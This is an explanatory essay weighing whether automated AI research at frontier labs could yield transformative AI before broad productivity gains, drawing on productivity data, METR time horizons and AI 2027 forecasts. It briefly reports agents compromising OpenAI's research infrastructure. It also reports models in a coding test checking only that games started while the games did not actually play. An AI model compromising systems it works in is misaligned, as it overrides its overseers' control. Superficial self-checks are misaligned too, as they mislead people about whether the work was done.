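# Whether transformative AI could emerge through automated AI research before broad economic gains

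## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree about how near it is. One common argument that it is far off is that AI has not visibly raised economy-wide productivity in national statistics, whereas a technology about to remake the economy would already have begun to do so.

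That argument fails if AI advances fastest in a place that national statistics barely cover. Some forecasters expect its largest early effects inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems there already do part of the work of designing, building and testing better AI systems, which is what "automated AI research" means. If that work sped up enough, a lab might have a transformative system while ordinary firms were still gaining little from earlier ones.

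### US productivity in late 2026

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) splits labor productivity growth into three parts: a better-qualified workforce, more capital per hour worked ("capital deepening"), and a residual called total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. Economists treat TFP as the best available proxy for technological progress because a firm can raise output per hour just by buying more machines, without finding a better way to do anything.

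US labor productivity is growing. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the nonfarm business sector, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6%, and the same release put manufacturing growth at only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies a lot; it was 2.1% in the second quarter. Growth over a full year is steadier, and the revised figure is 2.4%, slightly above the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Labor productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown about 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by Philip Luck, an economist at the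 Center for Strategic and International Studies.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. According to CSIS, this measure grew just 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew roughly 2.5%. So the premise that productivity has not moved is wrong for labor productivity but, on these figures, close to right for adjusted TFP.

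Economists dispute whether AI explains any of the recent rise in productivity. Optimists see the rise as an early benefit of the technology, and some official forecasts now lean the same way. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included an AI productivity gain in its baseline for future years for the first time. CSIS attributes most of the rise to firms reducing a surplus of workers. Many had kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound. Reducing that surplus raises output per hour even if firms adopt no new technology. Growth in labor input through 2025 was about 1.3 percentage points a year slower than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. In the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year between 1995 and 2000, from a norm of about 3%.

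Comparing industries is the more telling test, because if AI were behind the rise, the industries most exposed to it should have gained the most. CSIS tried six measures of exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. A measure of how many surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cuts, even with each AI measure included in the same regression.

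This is decent evidence about the years up to 2024, the last with published industry detail. It cannot settle much about 2026, because AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own came into wide use only after 2024. The third quarter of 2026 also fits the surplus-worker story less well than earlier quarters did, because output sped up while hiring stayed slow. GDP grew at a 4.3% pace, and payrolls rose by an average of only 63,000 a month. But that is one volatile quarter, and economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) explained strong productivity without AI, pointing to robust spending and a slowly growing labor force.

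Building data centers adds to the capital stock, and so raises measured labor productivity, even if nobody has yet learned to work better with AI. Comparing the 2010s with the period since 2023, Sytsma found that the contribution of capital deepening rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year and that of labor quality from about 0.2 to 0.4, while TFP improved only modestly. CSIS, however, reports that growth in capital input fell. Both findings can be true, because capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked, which speeds up if growth in hours slows more than growth in capital.

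Low TFP growth is weak evidence against AI raising productivity for another reason. National accounts often count the cost of developing a model, redesigning work around it and retraining staff as an operating expense, but count a new factory as investment. Firms in the middle of such a change therefore look less productive than they are. Economists call the resulting dip and later recovery in measured productivity the productivity J-curve. It could be hiding gains from AI now, but nobody can confirm those gains without measuring them.

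Stated fairly, the premise is that productivity has risen but nobody has shown that AI is the cause. The conclusion also requires assuming that AI on the verge of being transformative would already have noticeably raised national productivity. Gains in a small industry have only a small effect on the national total because, by Hulten's theorem, an industry's productivity gain counts roughly in proportion to its sales relative to GDP.

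### Two meanings of "transformative"

People use "transformative AI" to mean either a capability or an economic effect. In the first sense, AI is transformative once a system exists that could change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution if people put it to use. In the second, it is transformative only once that change has happened and is visible in output, employment and daily life.

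If "transformative" refers to economic effects, AI cannot be transformative before broad gains arrive, because those gains are what the word means. The order of events is in doubt only if the word refers to capability, so that is the meaning that matters for whether automated AI research could produce transformative AI first. Similarly, a working vaccine can exist in a laboratory freezer before infections in the country have fallen at all, and anyone watching only the infection figures would learn of it late.

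The distinction also helps two people tell whether they disagree. Someone who expects a transformative capability in 2028 and someone who expects a transformed economy in 2045 may have the same future in mind. They disagree only if the first expects the economy to follow within a year or two, or the second thinks the capability is decades away.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings. Training finds good values for those settings. In the first and longest stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge body of writing and code, and an algorithm adjusts the settings slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success.

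Four ingredients go into this:

- *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation in the training run itself.
- *Experiment compute* is the calculation that researchers spend on trying out ideas, usually on smaller models, before they commit to a large run.
- *Data* includes text and code, and increasingly also practice tasks with a way of grading the answers.
- *Researcher labor* is the work of choosing experiments, writing the code for them, and making sense of the results.

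Automated AI research first increases the supply of research labor. It can also help with data, since models can write practice tasks. It does not directly make chips, and a lab has to divide its chips among training, experiments and serving customers.

What researchers produce with their labor and experiment compute is mostly *software progress*: improvement in algorithms, data and training methods that gets more capability from the same computing power. To put hardware and software on one scale, forecasters use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress:

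effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

The efficiency term measures how many times as much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a lab uses four times as much training compute as it did a year ago, and its new methods need a third as much compute as the old ones for a given result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. If the supply of chips then stopped growing, effective compute could still rise, but only through further gains in efficiency.

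How much many automated researchers could raise that term depends on how easily labor can replace experiment compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a producer uses when their relative price changes by one percent. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits total output.

Take a pizzeria with cooks and ovens. Extra cooks can make up for a shortage of ovens to some extent, by preparing more carefully and never leaving an oven empty, but pizzas still have to bake. A standard formula, with equal weight on cooks and ovens, puts numbers on this. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is

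pizzas = 2 ÷ (1/cooks + 1/ovens)

where cooks, ovens and pizzas are all multiples of their starting level. Ten times the cooks with the same ovens gives about 1.8 times the pizzas, and no number of cooks, however large, will give more than twice as many. If the elasticity is exactly one, the formula becomes the square root of cooks times ovens. Ten times the cooks then gives about 3.2 times the pizzas, and there is no ceiling.

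In AI research, the cooks are researchers and the ovens are experiment compute, and much of the later disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between them. This elasticity is also why two similar-sounding quantities need separate names. *Researcher uplift* is how many times more research value a researcher produces per hour with AI than without it. A *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI's help than without it. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold researcher uplift would give a progress multiplier of only 1.8 for software progress. The multiplier for overall capability would be even lower as long as part of the growth in capability comes from buying more chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an outside evaluation that found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate,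 mostly because of AI, which suggests that multipliers above one already exist.

### Time horizons

Productivity figures measure an effect of AI rather than its capability. The most widely cited measure of capability is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces this measure and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each of the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%.

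*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon measure. The best model then managed about 50 minutes, and time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in some twenty months. This comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set.

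The 27 hours in a 27-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate applies to METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so it does not mean that a model can do half of everything a professional does in that time. The human times are also those of someone new to the project, who is slower than an experienced colleague would be. Success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

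The trend has held up better than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian recomputed the measure for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones.

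A larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to work that calls for judgment. METR's November update included some judgment tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result is especially relevant here because designing evaluations is part of AI research.

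### Three views

AI has improved rapidly at tasks close to AI research, and productivity has grown, but nobody can firmly credit that growth to AI. Three views of what comes next are compatible with this evidence. On the *labs-first view*, automated AI research could produce transformative AI, defined by its capability, before the wider economy changes much. On the *broad-automation view*, AI able to replace researchers could replace most other workers too, so economic gains come first or at the same time. On the *slow-adoption view*, the pace of AI's effects depends more on human and organizational change than on capability.

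## The view that AI transforms research labs first

The labs-first view goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, expected someone to build it within the twentieth century.

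Good's argument does not imply that labs would change first, because the owners of a machine that beats people at everything could use it across the economy straight away. The labs-first view requires less, since the system has to be very good at AI research but can be mediocre at most other jobs. Good also left open how long each round of improvement would take. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, the rounds slow down and there is no intelligence explosion.

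### The order of events in AI 2027

The best-known modern version is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the numbers behind the scenario in *Takeoff Forecast*. They divide AI research into implementing experiments (writing, running and monitoring the code) and selecting them (having ideas, choosing among them and interpreting results). They expect AI to master implementation first, because code is plentiful and easier to grade than a choice of experiment.

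| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier for software progress | Median years to the next milestone with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, on the same terms | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
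| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

These multipliers assume that training compute stays fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from growing training compute, so they roughly halve a high software multiplier when estimating its effect on overall capability.

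The dates are close together because each gap is the human research time divided by the multiplier. Research that would take humans four years takes about four months if the pace rises from 5 to 25 times normal over that period. The research in the next gap would take humans 19 years, but it also takes about four months because the pace is rising from 25 towards 250 times normal.

The first multiplier is small considering how strong the superhuman coder is. With 5% of its compute, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this speeds up coding about 100-fold but research only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still decide which ones to try. Most of the research gain comes from using chips better. The lab can put all its chips on its most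 promising project for a while (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). Copies of one model share blind spots, which reduces the gain slightly. Multiplying these factors gives 5.8, and they settled on 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same method to the superhuman AI researcher and got a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to be wary of the 5 as well. For the 25 they relied mostly on surveys. They assumed that a researcher with a tenth of the compute would progress at about 40% of the usual speed. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. By extrapolation, this cuts their progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so they progress about 7 times as fast as normal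 (30 × 0.22). Multiplying by 3 for the extra copies, by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and by roughly a half for lost diversity gives 26. The survey evidence is thin. The median answer of six AI safety researchers on the effect of less compute was 60%, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40% by judgment. The 2.5 draws on the answers of eight friends.

Nobody has experience above that level to survey. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what a 2,500-fold speed-up would take. One way is to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less compute for each, all at once. Any one of these would be remarkable. Kokotajlo and Lifland are themselves unsure, and their 80% interval for the last gap in the table runs from 2.4 human years to a million. But the labs-first view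 does not depend on a multiplier in the thousands, because a multiplier of 10 is enough for a lab to get through a decade of software research in a year.

### How the forecasters revised it

In December 2025, the group replaced this forecast with a three-stage model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the first stage, AI takes over coding until an "Automated Coder" can replace a lab's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, which is skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The third begins once AI does all the research.

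With its median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old model on comparable assumptions. About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding, since the old model left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that inflated the early speed-ups. Including experiment compute added about another year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added one more, and revised parameter estimates added the last. The forecasters changed their dates more because they had corrected their reasoning than because of AI's progress in the meantime. Their forecast is therefore a rough guide to dates, though it may still have the order of events right.

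The new model also implies a lower chance of an explosion. If AI does all the research and only its research taste keeps improving, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case. An explosion would then need more chips or some other help. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and 60% within three years.

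The dates have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were running at roughly 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027, and it added a simpler forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that an Automated Coder corresponds to about 20. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, this takes 21 months and ends around May 2028.

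Extrapolating time horizons and extrapolating AI companies' revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming what they already believed.

### Why labs might automate their own work first

Computers can grade much of the work in AI research, for example by measuring whether a training program runs faster or a model scores higher on a test. Developers can therefore both train and test AI on such tasks. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes one in which Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

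Clark concedes that AI cannot yet come up with radically new ideas but doubts that it needs to. Clark says the field advances mainly by scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) are rare. Clark gives a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. AI agents did worse on less tidy work. In a test of turning raw open models into useful ones, the best agents scored 25–28% in spring 2026, against 51% for the versions that human teams had made. METR also found that models designed no useful new evaluations, a further sign that their judgment lags behind their engineering.

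AI labs also use their own models. When an agent botches an experiment, the person who notices works for the company that trains the next version and can turn the failure into a practice task. An insurer with the same problem has to report it and wait, and the developer may never see the insurer's files. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that use of coding agents is growing faster among the company's researchers than among its other teams, which hints at a similar difference within a single company.

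A lab needs little permission from outsiders to speed up its research. A drug company that designs molecules faster still has to run clinical trials, whereas a lab can give an agent a new experiment the same afternoon. So far, most of the restrictions have come from the labs themselves. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted work with its Astra model to more secure environments. Within a week, Astra's share of the chips in the training runs that OpenAI tracked had fallen sharply, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, which suggests that the restriction redirected more research than it stopped.

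Labs also get the strongest models early. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026 and released it on April 7, according to the AI Futures Project. This six-week lead is short, and it matters mainly because a lab can make full use of it, while an ordinary company may take longer than that to approve a new tool.

The last reason is that an AI lab has more to gain financially from automating its research than a law firm, for example, has from automating contract review, which only makes that service cheaper. A better training method improves everything the lab sells as well as its next round of research.

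### The labs' stated aims

OpenAI has been the most specific about when it aims to automate AI research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman set goals in October 2025 of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. The company defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

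OpenAI itself set this goal, defined it and judged the result. The definition is also modest. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide what to scale up. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In AI 2027's terms, this shows progress in implementing experiments but gives little evidence about selecting them. The March 2028 goal also falls short of research without people, because the automated researcher it describes would make repeated improvements under human supervision.

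Other labs have been vaguer. Clark notes that Anthropic publishes work on automating alignment research, which is research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Google DeepMind, the most cautious of the three, says only that developers should automate such research "when feasible". A startup called Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million for the broader aim of automating AI research. All this shows where the labs are directing their effort, and an industry that aims at its own research first is more likely to automate that first. It is not good evidence that the labs will succeed, since ambitious goals help to attract money and staff.

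### What the view predicts for the economy

The labs-first view predicts that the economy will look fairly normal in the months before AI research is automated. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes daily life going on much as before while 10 million digital researchers improve AI in a data center. Productivity growth in those months could be strong or weak, depending on how companies are using earlier models. Someone who thinks AI is overrated would expect similar figures, so an ordinary productivity report is not evidence for either view.

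AI companies' own revenue could still grow large before research is automated. The write-up of the December 2025 model put frontier AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually, and did not forecast that labs would automate research while earning next to nothing. But even revenue of $500 billion would be less than half a percent of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion, so a very large AI industry could coexist with small gains elsewhere.

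In the 80,000 Hours account, once research is automated, the 10 million digital researchers become 300 million AI workers, smarter than people, in less than a year. Their owners first put them to work on making chips and robots and on scientific research, then on the rest of the economy. Existing companies could adopt them faster than earlier technologies because a digital worker can take over a job without anyone redesigning it. Physical production would follow more slowly, since someone has to build the robots and factories. In one growth model that 80,000 Hours cites, output grows 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. National statistics would therefore show little of this change until quite late, when growth would rise sharply.

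### What the view cannot do without

This view depends on AI learning to do research, including choosing experiments, well before it can do most other jobs. If the skills AI still needs for research, such as judgment and learning from little data, are the same ones it needs for ordinary office work, it would become able to do both at about the same time. Labs might still be transformed some months earlier, but that lead would be too short to matter much.

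Cheap research labor must also greatly speed up progress despite limited compute for experiments, and improvements must not get harder to find so quickly that the acceleration dies out. Both conditions depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

Another, less discussed premise is that a system that excels at improving AI can produce AI that is also good at medicine, engineering or running a company, which it must do to be transformative. Some of those abilities may require data that labs don't have and can't generate in a data center. The AI Futures forecasters describe their modeling of the step from research ability to general ability as very rough, so their later dates deserve less trust than their date for automated coding.

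Finally, this view assumes that labs will not slow down. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the companion forecast to AI 2027, assumes no slowdown by governments or by the labs themselves, and since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition looks less safe than it did in 2025. On the September weekend when OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

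## The view that automation of ordinary work comes first or at the same time

The labs-first view depends on AI mastering AI research well before it can do most other jobs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers who study trends in AI, argue that this is unlikely. They predict that AI will take over ordinary work in waves over several years or even decades, disrupting labor markets and changing public opinion before it causes explosive growth. They base their case on how much research is worth to the economy and on what AI must be able to do before it can replace a researcher.

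### What research is worth

Erdil and Barnett start from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that research and development (R&D) financed by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth from 1988 to 2022. TFP grew about 0.8% a year over that period, and labor productivity about 1.9%. They estimate that publicly funded research added another 0.2 points, so formal research explains about half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labor productivity growth. Capital deepening explains about half of labor productivity growth, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques.

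Erdil and Barnett then ask where extra AI workers would raise output most. The *output elasticity* of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one percent. It is about 0.6 for US labor, and they estimate that it is roughly a fifth as large for R&D, or 0.12. With these elasticities, doubling the economy's labor would raise output by about 52% (2 to the power 0.6 is 1.52), while doubling its research effort would raise output by about 9%. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so there is far more ordinary work to automate.

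One objection is that these figures understate the contribution of research, because much of its benefit spills over to people who did not pay for it. Erdil and Barnett respond by assuming, deliberately generously, that research causes all TFP growth. Under that assumption, estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply an output elasticity of about 0.3, so doubling research would raise output by about 23%, less than half the gain from doubling labor. In a recorded conversation with Erdil, Barnett added that spillovers also weaken the incentive to automate research, since a company like Anthropic would not devote most of its computing power to biology if other people captured most of the benefit.

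That reply works for biology but less well for AI research. A lab that finds a better training method can keep it secret and use it in its own next model, so it captures much more of the gain.

Another objection is that the figures describe research by people. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, can think hard for only a few hours a day and take nearly three decades to become scientists. AI researchers would not share these limits, so past returns to research may be a poor guide. Erdil and Barnett cite historical evidence that software libraries, better instruments and early AI coding tools had already automated parts of research with only marginal benefits. This point was reasonable in early 2025 but is weaker now that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI.

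Other commenters objected that curing diseases would be worth more than any gain in GDP. One author replied that the essay does not deny the importance of technological progress. Formal research is only one source of that progress, because running experiments and putting inventions into use also require infrastructure, equipment and other people's work. The claim is that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating other labor. Stated this way, it is plausible and compatible with research having a large effect. Erdil and Barnett think that automating all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

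### Why the value argument leaves the order open

Suppose that automating AI research is worth $100 billion a year from the start of 2029, and that automating ordinary work is worth $2 trillion a year from the start of 2034. By the end of 2040, automating ordinary work will have supplied about 92% of the total value, although it came five years later. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about where most of the value comes from even if the labs-first view is right about which is automated first.

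Erdil and Barnett think the economic value of work partly determines which work developers automate first, and they expect labs to earn more from agents that do routine office work than from models that reason like Nobel laureates. But a lab can use the same model to serve customers and do its own research, and in the AI 2027 scenario, the automated coders use only 5% of the company's compute.

Critics of the essay also argue that a shortage of chips would favor research. The first AI systems able to replace skilled workers may be expensive to run, so a developer with few chips would use them where an hour of work is worth most. AI researchers are among the best-paid workers. Their field also tolerates mistakes, because one good idea can make up for many bad ones, which is not true of a surgeon's work. A lab could also pay extra to run its research agents at ten times the usual speed before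 anyone could afford to run ordinary agents across the economy. These are good reasons to expect labs to automate their own research early, but they don't show whether the lead would be months or years.

Fortune reported that both authors were joining Mechanize, a startup co-founded by Tamay Besiroglu, who had also co-founded Epoch AI. This gives them a commercial interest in ordinary work being more valuable to automate than AI research. Mechanize builds simulated work tasks and sells them to leading AI labs, which use them to train models. Its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work, but it currently focuses on software engineering. That focus is consistent with the essay, since software engineering is ordinary, well-paid work. But it is also the skill that AI most needs to implement AI experiments, so Mechanize is currently helping to automate the labs' own work as well.

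### What a researcher's job requires

The timing argument opposes the labs-first view more directly. Erdil and Barnett think people expect AI to automate science early because they picture science as abstract reasoning, which AI does well. To test that picture, they judged which of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists need only reasoning with language, logic or mathematics. They counted six, including writing articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified, and the other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They also used GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and it classified much of the work as needing physical presence or complex use of a computer.

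From this they conclude that AI able to do all of a researcher's job would need to carry out long projects, keep track of a lot of context, handle many kinds of input and work with other people. Most other jobs need the same abilities and little else that is hard for AI, so by the time AI could replace researchers, it could already have replaced a large share of other workers.

Medical science involves physical tasks such as handling tissue samples, so it is an imperfect comparison for AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers. This difference weakens the argument because AI research is easier to automate than most science, and because AI that could do all AI research still couldn't stock shelves or repair a roof. The argument is then limited to jobs done at a computer, where research and ordinary office work both depend on completing long tasks.

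Erdil calls this ability agency, and in the 2025 conversation he gave a reason to expect machines to acquire it late. His argument starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find easy are hard for machines. Erdil's explanation is that evolution has probably optimized the skills in which people differ little from each other, which makes those skills hard for machines to match. People differ widely at chess. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to get from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion, which suggests that evolution never optimized people for the game. Almost everyone can adapt a plan when something goes wrong, so by this argument agency should be hard to automate.

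In 2025, Erdil saw no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, and noted that Claude took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game. METR's time horizon arguably shows such a trend, and it has risen steeply since, at least on tasks with checkable answers. This considerably weakens the argument as Erdil made it then.

The weakness persists, though. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* (Niederman, Yang and Erdil) describes a test in which models had 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models could compare their work with a perfect reference version, but most checked only that a game started. More sophisticated models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (both since replaced by newer models), sometimes got past the start menu, but none played the games. The resulting programs typically started games well but performed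 poorly once play began. A model with the same habit in research would confirm that an experiment had run but miss that it had measured the wrong thing.

Erdil's comments there are consistent with the 2025 essay, and neither author appears to have abandoned its argument in 2026. Both hold the broad-automation view, but their forecasts of when AI will transform the economy have been quite different. In the 2025 conversation, Erdil's median estimate for the start of sustained economic growth above 5% a year was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

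### What partial automation would do

The timing argument is about AI that can do a researcher's whole job. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) distinguishes full from partial automation. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon without replacing engineers, much as compilers already produce nearly all machine code. People would still decide what to build, plan features and coordinate with other teams. Software engineering could therefore be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates.

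If the same is true of AI research, what matters is how much a lab gains before AI can do the last tasks. A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose that every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, that AI does its share in no time, and that people spend the time they save on the rest. If AI does 90% of the work, people have only a tenth as much to do per project and finish ten times as many. Researcher uplift is then

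uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work automated)

The last two columns of the table show the progress multiplier implied by this uplift, calculated with the formulas from the pizzeria example and with compute held fixed.

| Share of research work automated | Researcher uplift | Software progress multiplier, elasticity 0.5 | Software progress multiplier, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
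| 80% | 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.0 | 10 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the last tasks hardly matters, because the multiplier is already close to its ceiling of 2. At an elasticity of 1, it would matter a great deal, but a lab could get a tenfold speed-up without it. These multipliers are optimistic for any given share, since people have to check AI's work and the agents use chips that experiments also need. Still, the labs-first view requires only that AI can do nearly all of a researcher's job and that the elasticity is fairly high.

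In more detailed models, the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends mainly on the tasks it performs and the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (a different Jones, at Stanford) use historical evidence to model automation in the production of both goods and ideas. They find that the resulting acceleration makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060, because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

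METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extrapolates current growth in compute and algorithmic progress instead. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. These results don't depend on AI fully automating coding or acquiring superhuman research taste. The previous model measures national output, and METR's measures AI research. If both were even roughly right, labs would change decades before the economy did.

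Full automation may also come long after partial automation. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on fairly difficult software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the results were cheap and easy to check. But he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

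Erdil and Barnett could answer that AI that can do 90% of research would also do much of an accountant's job, so ordinary firms would gain at the same time. That depends on how closely AI's skills in research and accounting are correlated.

### Whether AI needs practice in the wider economy

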